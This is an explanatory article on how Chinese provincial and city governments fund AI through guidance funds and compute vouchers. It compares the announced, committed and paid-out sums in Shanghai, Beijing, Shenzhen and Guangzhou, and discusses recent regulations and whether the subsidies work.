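# Chinese provincial and municipal government funds and computing subsidies for artificial intelligence

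## How a local government guidance fund works

Chinese provinces and cities put public money into artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. They seed investment funds that buy shares in AI companies, cover part of the cost of computing power rented by firms and laboratories, and support local data centres. Announcements about the funds are the hardest to interpret, because the headline amount may be a target, a commitment or money already transferred.

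A government guidance fund (政府引导基金) is an investment fund that a government seeds to draw other capital into industries it favours. Official documents mostly use a wider term, "government investment fund". The current definition of that term comes from the *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), issued by the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. It covers funds that a government at any level sets up through its budget, alone or with outside investors, to support industries and start-ups through equity investment and similar market methods.

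### From the city budget to a company

Guidance funds are commonly limited partnerships, like private equity funds elsewhere. The limited partners supply the money and have little say in how the fund invests it. The general partner runs the fund and chooses the investments. In *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, the Fudan University economist Lan explains that the general partner typically collects a yearly fee of 2% of the money contributed, plus about 20% of any profit above a baseline return of around 8% a year.

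Now take an invented city that wants more AI companies, and follow one yuan of its budget. The finance bureau pays the yuan into a mother fund, in which the city is a limited partner. The mother fund is a fund of funds, so it buys a stake in a sub-fund and becomes a limited partner there itself. The sub-fund's general partner pools the yuan with other investors' money and buys new shares in a start-up that writes software for robots. Only at this point does an AI company have the yuan, and it can spend it on engineers or chips. (If the sub-fund had bought old shares from an earlier investor, the start-up would have received nothing.)

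The government recovers its money, if it does, through an exit, in which the sub-fund sells its shares in the company. It can sell them after the company lists on a stock exchange, or sell them to the company's managers or to a buyer of the whole company. The proceeds, minus fees and the fund managers' share of profits, then go back through the chain of funds. Lan gives seven to ten years as the usual life of a private equity fund, so a city fund launched in 2025 may have no final result until the mid-2030s.

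Some guidance funds invest in companies directly, without the middle layer. The general partner can be a wholly state-owned company, a private firm that a small city hires because the city lacks expertise, or something in between. For example, Shenzhen Capital Group manages Shenzhen's large guidance fund, and the city government is the group's largest shareholder but owns only 28%.

Most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money from outside the sponsor's budget, according to Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study based on Chinese-language documents. Chinese officials call this outside money "social capital", a term that covers money from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks as well as private investors. By mid-2024, state-controlled and partly state-owned institutions accounted for more than 80% of committed capital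 in the whole Chinese private equity and venture capital market, according to the journalist 杨 (2025) in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*. A city that raises four yuan of outside money for each yuan it contributes may therefore be raising mostly other public money.

Sponsors often still have to offer other investors better terms. Luong and colleagues describe governments that gave up their own returns or agreed to absorb other investors' losses. Other governments put up more of the money themselves. 厦门市人民政府办公厅's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) raised the ceiling on the government funds' share to 70% under Xiamen's 5-billion-yuan science and technology venture fund.

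### What the size of a fund can mean

Suppose the invented city announces a mother fund of 10 billion yuan. Investors commit 6 billion, half from the city budget and half from city-owned companies. The mother fund agrees to put 2 billion into five sub-funds, whose investors have together committed 10 billion. A couple of years later, the funds' position might look like this:

| Stage | What the figure counts | Billion yuan |
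|---|---|---|
| Target size | Everything the mother fund hopes to raise | 10 |
| Committed capital | What investors have signed up to provide when the fund calls for it | 6 |
| Paid-in capital, investors to mother fund | What those investors have actually transferred | 3 |
| Approved investment | Stakes in sub-funds that the investment committee has agreed to buy | 2 |
| Paid-in capital, mother fund to sub-funds | What the mother fund has actually transferred | 1 |
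| Money that has reached companies | The mother fund's share of what the sub-funds have paid to companies | 0.6 |

All six figures describe the same fund on the same day, and a journalist could report any of them as the fund's size. The order of the middle rows can change, since some funds call for cash only after they have approved a deal. The gap between the top and bottom figures is normal for a young fund, but it is a sign of failure if the lower figures do not rise as the fund ages.

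Announcements sometimes give figures for two of the stages at once. When the Shanghai Future Industry Fund finished an expansion in September 2025, GMT8 Press' *Shanghai Future Industry Fund expands to 15 billion yuan* (2025) reported paid-in capital of 8 billion yuan, a little over half of the 15 billion yuan in the title.

The amplification factor is the total size of the sub-funds divided by the mother fund's own share in them. In the invented city it is 10 divided by 2, or 5. Shanghai's actual factor is close to this, at about 4.9. *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds* (Wang, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the city's fund of funds had put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 sub-funds with a projected total size of 23 billion. A higher factor means other investors put in more for each yuan from the mother fund, but it doesn't show whether they would have backed the same companies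 anyway.

It also invites double counting. An official who adds the invented mother fund's 10 billion yuan to the sub-funds' 10 billion gets a "20-billion-yuan fund cluster", but 2 billion of the sub-funds' money comes from the mother fund, so the real total can be at most 18 billion. For commitments alone, the sum is 16 billion and the real total is 14 billion. The error grows as the mother fund puts more money into sub-funds. Once it has placed all 6 billion at the same factor, the sub-funds will total 30 billion, which already includes all of the mother fund's money except fees. Adding the two would give 36 billion and count 6 billion twice.

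### Where the funds came from and why officials like them

Beijing opened one of the first guidance funds in 2002, for start-ups in its Zhongguancun technology district. The term first appeared in national rules in a 2005 decree on venture capital, in which ministries confirmed that central and local governments could set up such funds. A new partnership law, which took effect in 2007, gave the funds their legal form. In 2008 the State Council allowed them to operate as funds of funds.

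Little happened for some years after that. Then the money under management grew from roughly 40 billion yuan in 2013 to 212 billion in 2014 and more than a trillion in 2016, according to figures Lan cites from the research firm Zero2IPO. Lan traces this growth to a 2014 reform of the Budget Law. Local governments had been giving firms tax rebates and subsidies out of their annual budgets, and the State Council now strictly limited this. A higher-level government could also take any money they left unspent for two years. Guidance funds solved both problems, because a payment into a fund counted as an investment and used up the budget.

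The boom lasted until about 2018. Luong and colleagues attribute the slowdown that followed to a weaker economy, tighter regulation and the difficulty of finding good companies to invest in. By early 2020 the funds had raised less than half of their combined target.

Guidance funds also appeal to local governments as a way to compete with one another for companies. A city that buys into a company can ask it to open a factory or move its headquarters there, and a neighbour without a fund has less to offer. Local officials' careers depend partly on growth and new industry, so a fund in a fashionable sector is useful to them long before anyone knows whether it made money. Luong and colleagues also found that local bureaucrats often copied one another.

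Governments usually write this competition into contracts as a local reinvestment requirement (返投), which obliges a sub-fund to invest a set amount in companies within the sponsoring government's territory. The amount is normally a multiple of what that government put in. If one of the hypothetical sub-funds takes 400 million yuan from the mother fund at a ratio of 1.5, it must invest 600 million yuan in the city. Such rules narrow the sub-fund's choice of companies, whether or not they waste capital.

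### What a guidance fund is not

A guidance fund buys part of a company and shares in its gains and losses, whereas a grant is money the company keeps. When a fund invests 100 million yuan, the subsidy is whatever the company gained from terms that a private investor would have refused, not the full 100 million. That gain is much harder to measure than the amount invested.

A local government financing vehicle is a company that a local government owns and borrows through, traditionally for roads and land development. It owes its lenders a fixed sum whatever happens, whereas a guidance fund should owe its investors only their share of the results. The distinction is less clear in practice. Beijing has restricted new borrowing by the financing vehicles, and many are trying to become industrial investors. The credit analyst 周 (2025) points out in *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营* that joining a guidance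 fund gives them money from the finance bureau and some hope of future income. A vehicle known for its debts can therefore be listed among a fund's investors as "social capital".

City-owned companies also raise their own funds, which governments often regulate separately. Shanghai's state-assets regulator (上海市国资委) did so in April 2026 in its *关于进一步推动市国资委监管企业私募股权投资基金高质量发展的指导意见*. But if a government gives a state company capital specifically to pay into a fund, the State Council's 2025 opinions treat that in principle as government investment.

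Central ministries guided the creation of the national AI fund in January 2025. Its size is 60 billion yuan (US$8.2 billion), and it is meant to invest early and across the whole AI supply chain, from computing power to applications. The South China Morning Post reported that part of its money comes from the third phase of the national chip fund, which has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan, so adding the two funds' sizes would count that money twice. Double counting can also happen between levels of government, because the State Council encourages national funds to invest in local ones.

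### The rules since 2025

The State Council's opinions of January 2025 are the first national guidance from so high a level devoted to these funds, and they try to curb the competition for firms. Governments may not set up a fund "for the purpose of attracting investment", which in Chinese usage means luring companies from elsewhere. The State Council was much less strict about local reinvestment requirements, which it only "encouraged" governments to reduce or drop.

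A year later the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, began scoring funds on this. According to *新规破解科创投资痛点* by 张 (2026), an analyst at the Lianhe rating agency, a fund gets three points if its agreements contain no reinvestment requirement and none if the reinvestment ratio exceeds 1.5. It gets another three if it does not make companies move their registration. A local fund gets ten for putting at least 90% of its investment into industries on the province's priority list. A city could therefore keep its reinvestment rule, lose a few points and still score well, although the results affect a fund's access to finance and projects.

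The State Council also wants officials to accept losses. Evaluators should not judge a fund on one project or one year, and governments may waive a manager's liability for a failed investment if the manager did the work properly. This matters for AI start-ups, most of which will presumably fail. A manager who fears an inquiry into lost state assets will prefer companies about to list on the stock market, and Zhang lists this preference among the funds' current faults.

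Two smaller provisions concern the gap between a fund's announced and actual size. Managers of new funds should generally earn fees on paid-in capital or on the amount invested. At 2% a year, the hypothetical mother fund would pay its manager 120 million yuan on commitments but only 60 million on paid-in capital, so the manager gains less from a large announced size. The NDRC's working measures of January 2026, 国家发展改革委's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), require a new fund to enter a national register within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital. The measures also forbid funds to disguise loans as share purchases, a practice that adds to local governments' hidden debt.

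The Finance Ministry tried to prevent duplicate funds in 2015, when its interim measures, *政府投资基金暂行管理办法*, barred finance departments from setting up more than one fund in the same industry or field. The State Council repeated the ban in 2025 but added the words "in principle", which suggests that the original ban had not worked. The NDRC then told existing funds with clearly overlapping fields to adjust and to wind up in an orderly way when their terms end, and encouraged mergers.

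In June 2026 the State Council tightened the rules again in guidelines for the whole private fund industry, summarised in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026). Counties and urban districts may in principle no longer set up new government funds, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), a commentary from the Dagong rating agency. They can still ask a higher-level government for an exception, as they could under the 2025 opinions. The State Council has also moved from encouraging mergers of existing funds of the same type to promoting them.

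Shanghai issued trial measures against duplicate funds in October 2025. A month later, the suburban district of Qingpu cited them as a basis for its venture capital guidance fund rules, *上海青浦发展创业投资引导基金管理办法* (上海市青浦区人民政府, 2025). The central district of Huangpu's revised rules of July 2026, *黄浦区政府投资基金管理办法* (上海市黄浦区发展和改革委员会、上海市黄浦区财政局, 2026), prohibit a second guidance fund in the same field and at the same investment stage. Under that wording, one fund for young AI companies and another for mature ones would not be duplicates.

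## Announced fund sizes and the money paid out

By early 2020, Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with an announced combined target of 11 trillion yuan (US$1.55 trillion). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target, according to a study by Luong and colleagues published by CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre. These totals cover every industry, not only AI.

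Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, counted 1,849 funds by 2021. Only 480 (26%) had finished raising money and reached their target, while more than 61% were still raising. 633 funds (34%) had made at least one investment in a company or a sub-fund. Nobody appears to have published a comparable national count since, so these figures are best treated as historical.

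These figures may also overstate how many funds are inactive. The data come from Zero2IPO, which collects public records, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its database may miss some funds and investments and lacks dates or amounts for others. A county fund that bought a stake in a local factory without publicizing it could therefore look inactive. An earlier national audit of 36 funds in 11 provinces found that only six, or 17%, had made no investment, compared with 66% in the database. The samples differ, but missing records may well explain a good part of the gap.

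Funds in the west and north-east missed their targets more often than those in the eastern and central provinces, and 52% of the funds with a recorded investment were in the east. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that coastal governments could secure up to 70% of a fund's target themselves, while governments in the north might put in 10% and leave the fund's managers to find the rest.

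Wei and colleagues give several reasons for the shortfall. The best venture capital firms can raise money without accepting a government's conditions, so the firms that do accept them are often weaker and struggle to attract other investors. Good start-ups are also scarce. Almost every province set up a biomedical fund, for example, but only a few cities have a strong biomedical industry. Local leaders change posts every few years, and a new leader gains more from announcing a new fund than from rescuing a predecessor's. This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one interview and a single provincial case. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how a fund is doing, because much of the necessary information is private.

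Rich cities also had empty funds. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Some of that money had probably never left the city's mother fund.

### Shanghai's 100 billion yuan

Shanghai has the fullest public record of the four cities compared here. In July 2024 it announced 100 billion yuan (about US$14 billion) for new industries. According to *上海国资* (2024), the bulletin of the city's state-assets regulator, the total covers three mother funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI, and a separate fund for "future industries". The AI mother fund's share is 22.5 billion yuan.

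Caixin's *上海发布支持创投“十九条” 已设三大先导产业母基金* (2024) described nearly 100 billion yuan as committed capital, in funds that the city had already registered. Shanghai therefore started with investors signed up for almost the whole amount, a stage that many of the funds in the national statistics never reached.

A state-owned company, which this section will call SSCI Leading, manages the three mother funds. Reports of how much it has approved look contradictory until one puts them in order of date:

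- By the end of November 2025 the mother funds had approved 27.9 billion yuan for 31 sub-funds and 16 direct investments, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's report for 2025.
- In late January 2026 the total was about 41 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).
- By about the end of March it had passed 50 billion, according to a statement by SSCI Leading relayed in GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the accumulated investment decisions of the three leading* (2026).
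- In November 2026 SSCI Leading's general manager, Wen Zhi, put it at 60 billion, as Sina's *上海人工智能母基金拟参投3只子基金* (2026) reported.

The science commission's figure is lower mainly because it is older. But a rise of 13 billion yuan in two months is odd, since the whole first quarter of 2026 added only 8.2 billion. Either the mother funds approved many deals in December, or the commission left out something that SSCI Leading counts.

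The city government describes the 41 billion yuan as "invested" in its English text, which is misleading. By August 2026, SSCI Leading had paid out only 34 billion yuan, or 57% of the nearly 60 billion it had approved, according to the Securities Times article *上海国投先导，最近“有点忙”* (张淑贤, 2026).

The 34 billion also seems to cover a different set of funds from the announced 100 billion. It covers every fund that SSCI Leading manages, and these have total commitments of more than 100 billion. The announced 100 billion consisted of the three mother funds, which total 90 billion, and the future industries fund, which the same article lists under SSCI Leading's parent company. The three mother funds had therefore paid out at most 34 billion of their 90 billion, or 38%, after two years.

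### How much of it is for AI

There seems to be no public total for the money that the AI mother fund alone has approved or paid out. By November 2026 it had backed or proposed to join 23 sub-funds. Six of these, announced in January, were to receive 1.57 billion yuan in total, an average of about 260 million each. If its contributions to the rest are similar, the AI fund has promised its sub-funds about 6 billion yuan, a little over a quarter of its capital. This rough estimate leaves out the stakes that the fund buys directly in companies.

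SSCI Leading also gave a breakdown by industry for the first quarter of 2026. AI received 29% of nearly 600 million yuan in first-time investments and about 7% of 3.7 billion yuan in follow-on investments. Its share of the total was roughly 0.4 billion of 4.3 billion yuan, or a tenth. Chips received 86% of the follow-on money. A single quarter may be unrepresentative, but counting all of the 60 billion approved as AI funding would greatly overstate the amount going to AI.

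Some of the chip money supports AI. The mother funds have invested directly in Biren Technology, which designs AI chips, and the chip sub-funds chosen in January listed AI chips among their planned investments.

The national AI fund adds to the confusion because it is based in Shanghai and its size is also 60 billion yuan. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Shanghai Municipal Government guide for foreign investors, lists it beside the city's own separate 22.5-billion-yuan fund.

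### What "leveraged" means

Shanghai's largest figures are for money the funds have "leveraged". For example, the mother fund planned to put 1.57 billion yuan into the six AI sub-funds, and the city gave an amplification factor of about 5.8, which makes their combined planned size 9.1 billion yuan. Other investors would have to supply about 7.5 billion of that.

Under the mother funds' selection rules, *上海三大先导产业母基金子基金公开遴选细则（试行）*, a sub-fund must invest at least 70% of its paid-in capital in the industry of the mother fund that backs it. If the six sub-funds raise the full 9.1 billion they plan to, they must invest at least about 6.4 billion of it in AI.

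The same rules normally limit the mother fund to 30% of a sub-fund, or up to 50% for some small funds of strategic importance. At 30%, the factor is 3.3 even if the fund has no particular skill at attracting investors.

Official figures for the outside money that mother funds attract may include the mother funds' own contributions. In January 2025 the regulator's bulletin reported that the first 12 partner funds had a total size of 25 billion yuan, including 6.7 billion committed by the mother funds, and divided the first figure by the second to give a factor of 3.73. Three months later it reported that 3.65 billion yuan from the mother funds had attracted 17.2 billion of "social capital", a factor of 4.71, which is 17.2 divided by 3.65. If the calculation was the same as in January, the 17.2 billion includes the mother funds' 3.65 billion, and outsiders supplied about 13.5 billion.

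The claimed totals have since grown quickly. In November 2025 the regulator put the leveraged total for all four funds at 115 billion yuan. The figure for the three mother funds alone was nearly 200 billion in January 2026, more than 250 billion by the middle of the year and about 300 billion in November. The mid-year claim came with a factor of "more than six". Dividing 250 billion by six gives about 42 billion, well above the 34 billion that SSCI Leading had paid out from all its funds. The company was therefore probably multiplying the amount it had approved rather than the amount it had paid out. The 250 billion would then be largely the planned size of sub-funds that may not have raised their money yet.

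### Borrowing to enlarge a fund

Shanghai used special bonds to expand the future industries fund from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan. Local governments issue these bonds for particular projects, such as toll roads, whose income is supposed to repay the lenders. The fund invests in fields such as quantum computing and advanced nuclear energy, where a start-up may take a decade to produce any return. The city must start paying interest long before that, and it must repay the bonds even if these very uncertain investments fail.

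The fund also had too few deals to use all its cash. By the end of 2025 its investors had paid in 8 billion yuan, but it had approved only 3.3 billion, for 23 sub-funds and 15 companies.

### Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou

The AI and robotics fund that Beijing announced in February 2025 looks much larger than Shanghai's AI fund. A city official, Su Guobin, said it would have "up to" 100 billion yuan and last up to 15 years (Dou, *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups*, 2025). Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be less than 7 billion yuan a year. Dou does not say how much has been committed or paid out, or how the fund relates to eight industry funds that Beijing had set up earlier. If the 100 billion yuan refers to those eight funds, little of the money is new and some of it is for other industries.

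Shenzhen has announced a 10 billion yuan fund. Guangzhou announced a 20 billion yuan fund in April 2026 but capped the city's own share at 35%, so the city would contribute at most 7 billion yuan and need at least 13 billion from other sources.

The table gives amounts in billions of yuan. "Paid out" means money a fund has transferred to sub-funds and companies. An empty cell means no figure seems to be public.

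| Fund | Announced | Committed | Approved | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, three mother funds | 90 | 90 | 60 (Nov 2026) | |
| Shanghai, AI mother fund alone | 22.5 | 22.5 | | |
| Shanghai, all funds under SSCI Leading | | over 100 | nearly 60 (Aug 2026) | 34 (Aug 2026) |
| Shanghai, future industries fund | 15 | | 3.3 (Dec 2025) | |
| Beijing, AI and robotics | up to 100 | | | |
| Shenzhen | 10 | | | |
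| Guangzhou | 20 | | | |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money several times. Ranking the cities by the "Announced" column would also be misleading, because Shanghai's figures are commitments and Beijing's is a maximum.

### Does unpaid mean hollow?

An older Shanghai fund shows that it can be misleading to assume, early in a fund's life, that the unpaid part doesn't exist.

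The Shanghai Industrial Transformation and Upgrading Investment Fund, which did not specialise in AI, received 1 billion yuan from the city budget in 2017. From 2018 to 2020 it used on average only 20% of its money, according to an evaluation published by Shanghai's finance bureau. By the end of 2024 it had paid 818.5 million yuan into 16 sub-funds.

The evaluators put the fund's progress at 93.27%, which doesn't quite match their own amounts. The 818.5 million paid out is 91.8% of the 892 million the fund had committed to sub-funds, and 81.9% of the 1 billion it got from the budget. The official percentage is presumably meant as a share of commitments and contains a small error.

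The three mother funds are not slow by comparison. SSCI Leading's 34 billion yuan is about a third of its commitments, two years after the launch. Approvals that never lead to payments, as with the sub-funds that Shenzhen closed, are a better sign of a hollow fund than slow payment. The published figures for Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen's new fund are not enough to check for this.

The upgrading fund's example only partly justifies slow payment, though, because its evaluators did not accept the early delay as normal. They blamed the manager for having no yearly investment plan and for not proposing to withdraw commitments from sub-funds that were slow to form. The idle cash also earned less interest than it could have.

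Seven years after the start, the sub-funds had invested 16 billion of their planned 22.7 billion yuan, and less than half of that went to Shanghai's priority industries. The upgrading fund's exit period began in March 2023, but it had received back only 167 million yuan, about a fifth of what it had paid in, and four of the 16 sub-funds had returned nothing.

The fund's amplification factor was about 25, far above that of the AI sub-funds. But its stakes in its sub-funds were so small that they usually gave it only an observer's seat, with no vote on what the sub-funds bought. The evaluators thought this left the fund unable to target its support precisely at the industries the city cared about.

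Shanghai has since announced a second phase of the same fund. The planned size is 50 billion yuan, and the first 10 billion is in place, according to Fang (2025), *Shanghai launches two 50 billion yuan funds to drive industrial upgrading*. The evaluators recommended that the new phase focus on important industries that public funds, including those for chips, biomedicine and AI, do not yet fully cover.

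## Compute vouchers and other computing subsidies

A city that issues compute vouchers (算力券) pays part of a firm's or laboratory's bill for rented computing power and gets no shares in return, so the whole payment is a subsidy, as with a grant.

After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC issued guidance encouraging cities to offer vouchers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. The guidance was for "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme that builds large computing clusters in the energy-rich west. The vouchers were meant to help firms afford the new capacity.

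### From a rental contract to a payment

Shenzhen's science and technology bureau has published a detailed procedure in two guides. Firms that want a voucher follow 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), and the providers that later cash it in follow 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). The process has four steps:

1. A Shenzhen company, university or research institute signs a rental contract with a provider on the bureau's approved list. It must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on rented AI computing.
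2. It sends the contract to the bureau, which normally decides within 60 working days. The voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or 60% if the company is less than a year old. One applicant can get at most 10 million yuan a year.
3. The company uses the computing power and pays the provider its own share of the bill.
4. The provider claims the rest from the bureau, with invoices, bank records and evidence of the work. This takes up to another 60 working days.

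The city pays the provider afterward, and the company receives no cash. The subsidy covers only training a model and testing the results of that training, so a company that rents chips to run a finished chatbot for its customers does not qualify. The provider and the company cannot be related by ownership, which stops a firm from renting from its own subsidiary to collect the subsidy.

A voucher scheme's budget, the value of the vouchers issued and the value redeemed are separate totals, so a city may spend much less than the value it reports issuing. For example, a company might sign a contract for 10 million yuan of computing power and receive a voucher for 5 million. If it uses only 8 million yuan of computing power, the bureau will pay at most 4 million. If the contract expires before the company uses the voucher, the bureau pays nothing.

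In Shanghai, a company that applies for itself pays its computing provider first and then asks the city for money back. The city's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) planned four application rounds for 2026 in its *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). An accountant must certify what the company has already paid, excluding value-added tax for firms that can reclaim it. Spending on storage, networking and security services does not count. The provider can also apply on its customers' behalf through the city's computing platform.

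Shanghai's applicants must also show that they used the chips they rented. In the commission's sample form, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and documents 10,190 of them (88%) with logs. The commission uses the form to calculate and check the subsidy, so idle chips may reduce the payment.

In July 2026, Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, launched a platform that deducts the subsidy at the moment of purchase, so companies no longer have to wait for it (Beijing E-Town, 2026). The platform handles model vouchers, which pay for the use of existing AI models, usually through an online connection. E-Town had not yet launched its planned compute vouchers.

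### Rates and budgets

In its July 2025 measures, Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about US$84 million) for compute vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for vouchers to buy training data. The table compares these with the schemes in Shenzhen and E-Town. The rates are maximums, and amounts are in yuan.

| Scheme | Highest rate | Cap per applicant | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
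| Shanghai, compute | 30% | none in the general measures | 600 million |
| Shanghai, models | 50% | 5 million | 300 million |
| Shanghai, data | 30% | 5 million | 100 million |
| Shenzhen, compute | 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million a year | up to 500 million a year |
| Beijing E-Town, models | 65% | not announced | not announced |

Before any cap, a company that rents 10 million yuan of computing power could get a subsidy of 3 million yuan in Shanghai or 5 million in Shenzhen (6 million if the company is new). Shenzhen's cap applies only when rent exceeds 20 million yuan at the 50% rate, or about 16.7 million at the 60% rate for new companies.

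Shanghai subsidizes a smaller share of rent than Shenzhen, so each yuan of its budget supports more rentals. At the full 30% rate, Shanghai's 600 million yuan supports 2 billion yuan of rentals. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan supports 1 billion yuan at 50% and about 830 million yuan at 60%. Fifty applicants receiving the maximum subsidy would use up Shenzhen's budget.

Small, young firms in Shanghai can receive much more than 30%, since the city and its districts may together cover up to 100% of their rent for up to a year. Firms in designated "AI towns" can also receive vouchers worth up to 1 million yuan each for computing, models and data. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), omits the 100% rate.

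Other Shanghai agencies have added subsidies for particular industries. In September 2025, the city's market regulator encouraged districts to cover up to 30% of advertising firms' computing rent, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year per firm. In July 2026, the city offered up to 40 million yuan, four times Shenzhen's cap, to companies that rent computing power for industrial AI (Yicai Global, 2026).

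Press reports of Shanghai's subsidy budget vary widely. Jin (2025), in *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation*, put the subsidies at 10 billion yuan, ten times the official total for the three vouchers. The error probably comes from mistranslating the Chinese unit 亿 (a hundred million) as a billion. GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives the right total but attributes all of it to compute vouchers and describes it as annual, though the 2025 measures specify no period.

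In May 2026 the director of Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, Tang Wenkan, promised another 1 billion yuan a year for five years to help AI companies develop, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). Tang linked the funding to a policy of letting companies use computing power, data and models first and pay later. He did not say how the city would divide the money, so the full 5 billion yuan cannot be counted as vouchers.

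### How much have the cities paid?

Shenzhen's budget does not show how much the city spends on compute vouchers. In *关于深圳市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算草案的报告*, the city's finance director, 赵 (2026), put research and development funds for 2026 at 9.1 billion yuan. The science and technology bureau's own budget (深圳市科技创新局, 2026) divides that sum into five lines. One of them, 2.84 billion yuan for applied research, includes "innovation vouchers" alongside technology projects, international cooperation and support for young founders.

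Compute vouchers probably belong in that line, because the bureau issued them under its innovation voucher rules in 2024. If so, the full 500 million yuan would be about 18% of it. But the bureau gives no separate amount for the vouchers, and its application guide says only that its total research funds limit how many it can issue.

Redeemed amounts are even harder to find. No total or list of recipients was found for Shenzhen, although the bureau's procedure includes a public notice before it pays. Redeemed totals are also missing from Shanghai's measures and application notice and from E-Town's announcement. The budgets in the table are therefore best read as ceilings, like the target size of a fund.

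### Subsidies for chips and data centres

Cities also subsidise the companies that build computing capacity. Shanghai offers up to 10% of the cost of installing domestically controlled AI computing facilities. The city aims to have 200 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2027, more than 70% of it domestically controlled, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025). Shanghai had more than 160 EFLOPS in May 2026, but the published total does not show how much of that runs on Chinese chips.

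Beijing proposed subsidizing local companies' purchases of Chinese-made graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. Under the draft policy, the subsidy would be proportional to the investment in a computing project. The draft did not include an amount or a method for measuring the investment, so the cost cannot be estimated. Beijing aimed to make its AI computing infrastructure self-sufficient by 2027.

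One Shanghai policy pays to install Chinese chips, but the city's vouchers do not seem to favour them in the same way. The commission's sample audit lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 next to Huawei's Ascend 910B. These are only examples, but they suggest that a company can claim for renting American chips that US export controls have made scarce in China.

Local governments could also subsidise electricity for data centres. This would matter most for those with less efficient chips, which use more power for the same work, and it would benefit AI companies only if the data centres lowered their rents. None of the twelve measures in Shanghai's 2025 package subsidises electricity, and Shenzhen's vouchers cover only the computing service.

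### Do vouchers work?

The main argument for vouchers is that they help small firms that can't afford to train a model. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts a typical voucher at about US$140,000 to $200,000, which it considers enough to train a small specialised model but far too little for a large general-purpose one. Zhejiang province has offered more, up to 8 million yuan. The institute also finds that China's biggest technology companies still dominate access to advanced computing clusters.

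How much a scheme helps small firms depends on its caps and minimum spending requirements. Under 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), a small or medium-sized company could get up to 3 million yuan a year and a large one up to 2 million. The 2025 guide raises the cap to 10 million for all companies, five times the previous limit for large ones. It also requires every applicant to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year, which excludes very small companies that rent only a few chips. In 2024 this minimum applied only to new firms that wanted the 60% rate.

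The timing of subsidies also matters, because a start-up that has to pay the whole bill and wait for a refund may run out of cash first. Shenzhen's system puts less strain on such a firm's cash than Shanghai's standard procedure, and E-Town's puts even less. Shanghai's "use first, pay later" policy would fix much of this problem if it covers enough companies.

Supporters also hope that vouchers will bring users to idle data centres. This seems plausible for chips that nobody would otherwise rent, since a discount can attract new customers at little extra cost to the provider. But where chips are scarce, such as in a city where every available H100 is already in use, a 30% voucher can only help one company outbid another or let the provider charge more, in which case the provider keeps some of the subsidy.

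A city can have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time, because chips that are useless for training a particular model may sit unused while companies queue for better ones. Limiting vouchers to underused chips would keep the subsidy from raising the price of scarce ones. Neither Shanghai's nor Shenzhen's general rules include such a limit.

The rules somewhat favour local suppliers. To join Shenzhen's list, a provider must be based in the city or have a branch there, and offer at least 300 petaflops, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025). That is roughly the capacity of a thousand A100 chips. A national cloud company can easily open a branch, so the size requirement is probably the greater obstacle, and it protects large providers from smaller competitors. In E-Town, companies must buy through a platform run by JD Cloud, whose parent company is headquartered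 in the zone, although the platform offers various commercial and open-source models.

The hardest objection to answer is that vouchers may pay for computing power that firms would have rented anyway. If the Shanghai company with a 10-million-yuan rental and a 3-million-yuan subsidy would have rented 8 million yuan of computing power without the voucher, the city has spent 3 million yuan to get 2 million yuan of extra use. If the company would have rented the full 10 million, the voucher has only raised its profits. The 2 billion yuan of rentals that Shanghai's budget can support therefore doesn't measure extra AI development.

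Shanghai's usage logs show that a company used its chips but not what it would have done without the money, so they can't establish how much extra computing the subsidy caused. No study measuring this has turned up for any of these schemes. Shenzhen could test it fairly well with its own records by comparing companies just above the 500,000-yuan minimum with similar ones just below it, provided that few firms increase their rentals merely to qualify.

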